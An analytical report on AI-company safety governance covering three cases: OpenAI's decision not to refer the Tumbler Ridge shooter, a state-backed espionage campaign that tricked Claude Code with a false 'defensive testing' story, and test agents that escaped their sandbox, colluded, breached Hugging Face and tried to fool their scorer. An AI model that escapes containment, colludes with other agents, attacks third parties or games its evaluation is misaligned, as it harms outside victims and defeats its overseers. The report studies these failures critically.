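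Much of the coordinated litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that designing it for emotional intimacy was a product defect. If they win that argument, OpenAI could be liable for harm caused by a chatbot's personality, as manufacturers are for harm caused by defective parts.

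## The Tumbler Ridge account: a moderation team and a threat to life

In June 2025 OpenAI's moderators dealt with a user who might be dangerous to other people, whereas the flattering GPT-4o update had put ChatGPT's own users at risk. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. The B.C. government (2026) counts another 27 wounded, slightly more than in early reports.

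### From an automated flag to a ban

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's handling of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. Her letter and The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) describe four steps:

1. An automated system looks for conversations that may break OpenAI's usage policy. In June 2025 it flagged an account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days.
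2. People read the flagged conversations. They decide whether the user broke the rules and whether the case warrants a referral to the police.
3. OpenAI acts on the account. It closed this one the same month.
4. OpenAI refers the user to the police only if the conversations show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It concluded that these did not.

A ban needs much less evidence than a referral. Reviewers can tell whether a message breaks a rule by reading it, but to judge whether someone will commit violence, they have to predict the person's offline behavior from their messages alone.

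A ban also does little to protect the public. The user opened a second account and carried on. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it failed to detect her, and the company found the second account only after her name became public.

### Who decided not to call the police

About a dozen employees debated the case, according to the Journal. Some read the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but leaders decided against it. The Journal's arguments against alerting police come from the company, not from individual reviewers. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family.

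Fortune (2026) later summarised the same report as saying that the staff themselves had decided not to call. That would mean the reviewers misjudged the case, rather than that their superiors overruled them, but the Journal's own text is better evidence.

The victims' lawsuits allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overrode that recommendation. One complaint adds that Altman ratified the decision. It makes these claims "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe them but do not claim to know them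 first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations plays any part in such decisions. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. He did not say who made the decision, and OpenAI has not disclosed it.

If the plaintiffs are right, trained reviewers thought the case serious enough to report and someone senior disagreed. The remedy would be to let reviewers appeal. If OpenAI's account is complete, the staff applied the test correctly and the test was too strict. O'Leary's letter describes changes to the test but no way for a reviewer to challenge the outcome. By September 2026, OpenAI did have a way for employees to raise a disagreement if they thought it should publish a case of a model misbehaving.

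### Privacy and false alarms

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues for a high threshold in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He says a duty to report more users would push companies to watch everyone more closely and could lead to police investigations over harmless messages. The same duty would presumably extend to email, text messages and documents stored online, and so to nearly everything people write. Geist accepts that reporting this account would have been better in hindsight, but thinks the company should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it.

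A hypothetical calculation supports Geist's worry about harmless users. Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week, the figure in eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). The other numbers are invented. Suppose one user in ten million, or 80 people, is planning an attack. An automated detector flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. Reviewers then refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users to the police.

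| Stage | Planning an attack | Harmless | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users in a week | 80 | 800 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 72 | 800,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Referred to the police | 65 | 8,000 | About 1 in 124 |

The police would hear about 8,000 harmless people in one week, and more than 99% of the referrals would be false. For half of the referrals to be correct, the detector and the reviewers together could wrongly refer only one harmless user in about 12 million. The example's rate of one in 100,000 is already very good. Real reviewers might well do worse, because people can misjudge the same cases that software gets wrong, such as a novelist's research or a teenager showing off.

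This is a strong argument against sending every automated flag to the police, which OpenAI does not do, but a weaker one against referring the Tumbler Ridge account. By the time a dozen employees were debating it, the relevant odds were those of someone whose messages had alarmed people who read such messages for a living, rather than those of a random user or even a random flagged user.

The ratio also doesn't determine how many false alarms are acceptable. If the police could prevent one in ten of the attacks they heard about, the example implies roughly 1,200 needless referrals for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that if a referral meant a phone call to a local officer who knew the family, but far fewer would if it meant armed police at the door.

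### The case for a lower threshold

The weakest part of OpenAI's test was its requirement that a threat be "imminent". The attack came eight months after the ban. US prosecutors, who charged a man in October 2026 with conspiring in the attack, allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations from November 2025. This supports OpenAI's view that nothing was imminent in June. But a test of imminence that is applied only once can miss a person who becomes more dangerous later, and a ban makes a second review less likely.

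A company also has only part of the relevant information. According to the Journal, local police had visited the user's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The messages OpenAI knew about and the guns the police knew about could each look inconclusive alone, but a referral would have given the police both pieces of information.

British Columbia goes further in its lawsuit against OpenAI, claiming that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that no court has tested the claim. "Could have" is fair. Officers who knew the household from earlier visits would have had good reason to take a tip seriously, but their previous interventions had not removed the danger.

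Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the underlying problem is self-regulation, since the only people who examine these safety systems also profit from them. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. A legal duty would take some of the decision away from executives with a reputation to protect. But companies would also have a reason to report doubtful cases to protect themselves, and the police would receive more false alarms of the kind shown in the table.

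### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had already begun to relax its test before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company had brought in mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts to refine it. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone planning violence will not mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot, which suggests that reviewers had previously looked for those details. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

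The letter doesn't specify whether anyone had applied the new criteria to accounts banned under the old ones. Solomon evidently saw this gap. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported on 5 March that the minister wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the RCMP.

OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to review the thresholds of its automated detectors periodically, and to direct users in distress to local help. It also agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, which it seems to have needed. The provincial government says its officials had a prearranged meeting with OpenAI the day after the shooting, and that OpenAI did not mention the account. According to Seek Your Sounds, the company asked the province for the RCMP's contact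 details a day later.

Canadian politicians wanted more than promises from OpenAI. Ministers were disappointed by their first meeting with the company, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The B.C. government (2026) asked Ottawa for national standards with clear thresholds for reporting. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026), urged the federal government to include chatbots in a planned law on online harm.

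Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and, each year, the number of users they report. The figures OpenAI publishes about its dealings with the authorities cover requests from governments, not warnings that OpenAI volunteered. For July to December 2025, it reported 224 requests for data other than the content of conversations, 75 for content and 10 emergency requests. Without a count of referrals, and of how many the police found useful, neither side can show that the threshold is too high or too low. O'Leary's letter commits the company to work on transparency about its referrals, without promising numbers.

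### The lawsuits

Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman that month, and thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the second group of suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province said in July that it would sue too, and on 21 September it announced that it had filed suit. All the suits are in federal court in California.

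In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims so that they could be heard in British Columbia, arguing that the case involves the province's police, schools, gun regulation and mental-health care. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States. On 7 December the company argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police, and that its position differs from that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)).

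The plaintiffs also blame the chatbot's answers, so the dispute is partly about deployment safety. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites reporting by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised the user on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI counters that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

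Those figures support OpenAI on the chatbot's conduct but raise a question about its moderation. OpenAI's filing describes how she reacted to updates from autumn 2025, after the ban, so she was still receiving cautious answers on the second account. The company has not disclosed how many of the refusals came after the ban. If there were many, the model repeatedly refused dangerous requests while nobody at OpenAI connected them to a person.

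On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the conversations sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives. Outsiders should then be able to see how specific the June 2025 messages were, but not how the reviewers interpreted them.

### A threat below every safety framework

OpenAI's safety frameworks were of almost no use to the people who handled this account. The lower of their two thresholds, in a framework published after the shooting, is more than 50 deaths. Lowering it to eight would not have helped much, because the frameworks assess what a model enables people to do in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, and a shooting with ordinary guns needs no advanced AI. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide what to do with something it had learned about a person. Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw similar boundaries,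 leaving most everyday abuse to their usage policies.

O'Leary's letter therefore relies on the usage policy and the referral protocol and mentions no safety framework. Dangerous models and dangerous users differ in who makes the decision as well as in which rule applies. OpenAI has published a chain of authority for decisions about a dangerous model, which ends with a board committee. It has also published its test for calling the police about a dangerous user, but not who makes the final decision.

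## The spying campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In September 2025, three months after OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account, Anthropic caught a group of spies using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's moderators had to guess from a user's messages what she might do offline, but Anthropic's investigators were dealing with attacks that Claude itself was carrying out, in response to requests that mostly looked like routine technical work.

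Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, describes a spying campaign by a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

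The spies worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They chose a target and entered it into software they had built, which split the attack into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, and copied and sorted data. It also kept notes so that other people could take over the access later. The spies approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take.

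The attack went on long enough to trigger detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team banned accounts as it found them, and the company notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic did not disclose how long the group had been active, how many accounts it used, or whether software or a person first detected the attack.

In the security industry, threat intelligence means studying who attackers are and how they work. Threat intelligence teams usually watch for outsiders who might attack their employer. At an AI developer, they also have to study the company's own customers, which is why Anthropic's team is part of Safeguards. OpenAI's counterpart is Intelligence and Investigations, whose advice is in dispute in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

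### How much the AI did

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed, volume and pattern of its requests. In a shorter summary, Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of stealing a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did only about 3% to 5% of the work, but they chose whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal. Anthropic's description of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention" is therefore rather misleading about who was in control, though it fairly describes how the labour was divided.

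Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Some of the 80% to 90% of the work that Claude did was therefore wasted.

Anthropic also overstated the attack's speed. It first wrote in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". That is still too fast for a person, but the first figure was wrong by a factor of hundreds or more, and speed was one of the main reasons for calling the attack autonomous.

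Outsiders could do little to check the rest. AI CERTs, a certification company, mentions researchers who urge caution because the campaign has had little independent validation. ICAEW, an accountancy body, compared Anthropic's account with a Google paper from the same period, which found that existing AI attack tools were still being tested and were not very successful. Security companies usually publish technical indicators, such as attackers' network addresses and file signatures, so that other defenders can search their own records, but Anthropic's report contains none. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, so file signatures might not have helped much, but network addresses could have.

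Anthropic shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. This may have helped the victims, but nobody else could use it to test the claim about China or the number of intrusions. The company's next big misuse report, in September 2026, has sections for indicators of compromise, which partly answers this objection for newer cases. But The National (2026) quotes a user of X who complained that Anthropic was again making claims that nobody could verify.

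The doubts apply more to the "first of its kind" label than to the basic story. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a case in which its own safeguards failed. However, describing how capable Claude is at hacking also advertises it to defenders, and the company ended its report by recommending AI for defence.

### What each team could see

A content filter assesses a request mainly by what it asks for. People who test their own company's defences scan networks and check passwords every day, and the spies' software gave Claude these same tasks without revealing the plan behind them.

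In an invented example, one in 10,000 accounts that do security work belongs to an attacker, and attackers are 1.5 times as likely as honest testers to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account is hostile is only about 0.015%. After 30 independent requests, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000, and the chance is about 95%. But if the attacker spreads the 30 requests evenly over ten accounts, the chance for each account is only about 0.03% unless somebody notices that the accounts belong together.

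Real requests aren't independent of one another, and an honest security tester might send a similar series. The difference between a tester and a spy is whether the target agreed to the test, and Anthropic cannot learn that from the conversation alone.

Anthropic's security staff had even fewer signs of the campaign to detect. As far as the company has disclosed, nobody broke into its systems or accessed its model weights. The victims were third parties, and Claude Code was running as usual.

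The staff who evaluate catastrophic risks had anticipated the danger, but only in general terms. Before the campaign became public, Anthropic had reported evaluations in which models' cyber capabilities doubled in six months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also track cyber capabilities in their safety frameworks. Such tests can show that a model could help run a spying campaign, but they can't detect one. The campaign also fell far below the frameworks' thresholds for deaths and damage.

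Anthropic credits the investigation to its Threat Intelligence team and doesn't say what other teams noticed. The table is a reconstruction of what each team could have observed, roughly in order.

| Stage | Who | What they could observe | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Catastrophic-risk evaluators | A fast-growing ability to find and exploit weaknesses | Who would use it, and against whom |
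| Each request | Safeguards' automated classifiers | One plausible task from a self-described tester | The plan connecting the tasks |
| Each session | Alignment researchers, if someone showed them the transcripts | A model that believed an unproven story and invented results | Whether the target had agreed |
| Several days and accounts | Threat Intelligence | Inhuman speed, persistence and many targets | Most of what happened inside victims' networks |
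| After a break-in | The victim's security staff | An intruder using stolen passwords | Which AI accounts directed the intruder |
| Throughout | Anthropic's security staff | Normal activity on Anthropic's own systems | The whole campaign |

Threat Intelligence was in the best position to combine this evidence. It could compare accounts, and Anthropic could ask a suspected victim whether it had ordered a test. Neither the evaluators nor Anthropic's security staff would normally have a reason to ask.

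### The method spreads

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that the 2025 method had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Publicly available software such as PentAGI now reproduces much of the spies' set-up.

One case was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it if they had. Across the report's hacking cases, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, as they had in 2025.

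Criminals have also used the method. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole companies' keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key makes the attacker look like an established customer, so investigators may first suspect that customer.

Technical skill has also become a poor warning sign. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they orchestrate AI rather than by how skilled they are. A filter that looks for sophisticated code could miss them.

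Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) became more alarmed during November 2026. At the start of the month, its chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned of attacks by AI agents that had been under way since September.

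Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks, such as PentAGI, with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, at least for now.

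The open models matter most for how AI companies divide the work. When attackers run a model on their own computers, its developer can't ban their accounts or read their conversations. Only the victim, or an agency that hears from many victims, can find the pattern.

A week later the NCSC published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The November warning's reassurance that attackers were only using old weaknesses may therefore not hold for long.

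### Joint investigations

One remedy is a permanent team, drawn from several departments, that investigates misuse. Threat Intelligence should run it because it has the account records and the contacts with victims. Evaluators would tell the team which of the model's abilities have become dangerous, and security staff would bring experience in tracing intruders. Alignment researchers would study why a false story worked on the model, and could use their findings to train it.

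Anthropic already does part of this. It used the 2025 case to improve its cyber classifiers and policies on cyber harm, and began building early-warning systems for autonomous attacks. According to ITPro, OpenAI has told customers that it has dedicated programmes for threat intelligence and insider risk. Someone would still have to connect the work of the two programmes if, for example, an employee were helping an outside attacker.

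Joint investigations can uncover an attack that no filter would catch, but they usually start late. By the time Anthropic stopped the 2025 campaign, the spies had broken into several organisations. Investigators also need records of conversations, which Anthropic has promised many customers not to keep.

### Verified users

The other remedy is to reserve strong cyber capabilities for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

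OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access that the company created in August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around an ordinary model, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. On OpenAI's own test of advanced hacking requests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and only 2.0% without them, because the model itself still refused. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Almost all the gain on this test came from using a different model, so OpenAI most needs to control access to the specialised one.

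Applicants must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and since September individual members have needed a physical security key. OpenAI reported that by autumn the programme covered thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations.

OpenAI was more careful with its next specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model on 5 November and rated its hacking ability Critical. According to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026), only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could supercharge attacks.

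Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, for up to 75 users. Testing firms need evidence such as an accreditation, and in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance.
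- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

These checks address the lie that worked in 2025, when the spies only had to claim that they worked for a security firm. A firm that wants Red Team Access now has to prove that it is one. But Anthropic takes an organisation's word that it has permission for each test, so a spy inside an approved firm could still attack someone who never agreed. A state could also set up a plausible company, although Anthropic considers whether someone could divert an applicant's access or compel the applicant to provide it.

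Stolen access is a more immediate problem. Anthropic requires verified users to replace their keys at least every seven days, and plans to ban keys even from the lowest tier on 15 December. A seven-day limit would have cut off the ShinyHunters affiliates' stolen key at least two weeks earlier. The limit would not affect open models, and resellers may find ways around the checks.

Restricting access also hinders defenders. Many had seen frontier models refuse a large share of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A small charity that can't pass verification may have to protect itself with a weaker model than its attackers use.

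Trust and safety staff should run verification, since they already assess customers and can close accounts. They seem to be involved at Anthropic, because a customer, Fintable (2026), has published an email about the programme signed "Anthropic's Safeguards Team". Catastrophic-risk evaluators should decide which capabilities need the extra checks, and security staff should set the rules for keys and logins. OpenAI's August announcement did not name the team that approves applicants.

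Verified accounts may still need investigating, because an approved user can start misusing the account or someone else can take it over. Anthropic generally requires verified users to let it keep their data, and by default people review automated warnings. However, organisations with a special exemption can use the programme internally without data retention. Investigators would have the least evidence about these customers, who have access to unusually strong hacking tools.

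Threat Intelligence therefore needs the power to suspend a verified customer quickly, even a bank or a security company that pays a lot. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at any time, but its published rules don't specify who makes that decision.

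## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was trying to measure how well the models could hack. No person had picked the target or ordered an attack, whereas people chose the targets in the 2025 spying campaign, even though Claude did most of the work. OpenAI's staff had received three warnings in the seven weeks before the break-in.

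The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and meant them to work separately. But the agents all fetched software packages from the same internal server. They found ways to reach the internet through this server and left notes for one another on it.

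Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, ran about 95% of the agents involved.

### The warnings and who received them

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of the dates. An agent in a training run left the first note on the server on 12 May, asking others to upload a file it couldn't find. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden access. OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was or whom the team told.

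On 27 June a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents had gained administrator access to the server a day earlier, and they kept it for more than a week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use crashed the server. The staff who came to fix the outage found signs of an intrusion, so they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

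On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access keys that users had exposed online, and shared them on a new message board. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed none of this. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

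| Days since first observation | Date | Who received the warning | What they learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board; agents had reached the internet | Not disclosed |
| 32 | 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the network and using the board | Let the test continue |
| 40 | 5 July | Security incident responders | Someone had taken over the package server | Rebuilt the server; resumed tests on 7 July |
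| 46 to 48 | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI | An intruder was inside Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 52 | 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | Asked about its own data |
| 54 | 19 July | Security responders | Something was using internal credentials oddly | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 55 | 20 July | Security responders | The agents had keys stolen in the Hugging Face attack | Told Hugging Face and began containment |

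OpenAI therefore took its first containment measures about 55 days after the first observation. It stopped all training and use of the main research model five days later, and on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family.

The delay on 19 July was shorter but harmful. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents were reading what turned out to be 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

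### Why the May observation did not help in July

OpenAI wrote that in early July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". It did not explain why, and wrote that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. OpenAI also conceded more in one document than in the other. The technical report states that some of the signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states that they "should have".

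The wording about leaders matters because other people knew. The responders on 27 June had identified the board a week before the outage. So the information did not get from the internal team to the security staff, or from the on-call staff to the people in charge of incident response.

The observations also looked different to people with different jobs. To a security responder, the July outage was a break-in through specific vulnerabilities, and the job was done once those were fixed. An alignment researcher would have worried about the agents themselves, because they had learned to cooperate and get around restrictions despite being isolated, and would presumably try again. This fits OpenAI's account, which said staff had not yet understood the "broader containment and alignment implications". The first note in May would also have been easy to dismiss as a quirk, because an agent asking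 strangers for a missing file doesn't look like the start of a cyberattack.

Press reports of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August make the company sound better informed than its later post does. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's later post said the board was cleared as a "side effect" of rebuilding the server. If staff cleared the board on purpose, they restarted the tests knowing that the agents were coordinating. The post instead suggests that they cleared it by accident and restarted the tests without knowing what they had interrupted, but it comes from the company whose judgement is in question. OpenAI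 has not disclosed who approved the restart.

### Safeguards for products but not for tests

OpenAI already had tools that would probably have caught the agents, but it used them mainly on products and on its employees' coding agents. These tools included classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions for models to stay within bounds, and an "auto-review" model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI also monitored many models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work), but none of these protections covered the ExploitGym runs.

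OpenAI had a good reason to leave off some of the safeguards. A hacking test should measure the most a model can do, and a model that refuses the task scores badly whatever its real ability. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason in its first announcement, on 21 July, writing that it had "intentionally" left deployment safeguards off.

But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a program that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person leaves the score unchanged unless somebody steps in. OpenAI explains the gap by saying that its monitoring had focused more on coding by employees than on research workloads. So the models people used had the strongest safeguards, and a more dangerous model that nobody was meant to use had fewer. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

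After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models would attack infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the models ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. This is a big improvement, but not enough to rely on alone. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers out of 700, and in the incident a single agent found the access keys that the others used.

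### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

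One agent appointed itself coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked and how to fool it. The usual account, which OpenAI gave in its July announcement, was that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they reasoned that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their forged flags and passed without the attack.

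This is valuable evidence about the agents but weak evidence about OpenAI. The company and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. The scope excluded how OpenAI had investigated the incident, how well its safeguards worked, what it planned to change, and the events in May. The investigators could not check the claim that the message board's significance was "not apparent" to leaders, and nobody else outside the company has published a check of it.

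They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and could not run the main research model, which the company had locked away. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

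OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their findings.

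### Misalignment, weak security or poor coordination?

OpenAI filed its July announcement under "Security". Its technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, but no chapter on how staff handled the warnings. Outsiders have disagreed about the cause along similar lines.

There is a strong case that the break-in was an example of misalignment. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways that nobody intended. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then helped with it, while a few called it unethical and left. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their proper tools failed,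 and were sometimes rewarded for it. Impossible tasks made this worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The timeline supports this reading too. The agents got out in May, June and July, and each time OpenAI closed a route, they found another. On 19 July a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Because the problem kept recurring through new routes, the underlying fault was probably not in the routes themselves. But misalignment explains only why the agents behaved as they did, not why OpenAI let them continue for weeks after people had noticed.

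The second reading is that this was an ordinary security failure with an unusual intruder. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes this case most bluntly in his lawsuit against OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement of the incident was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

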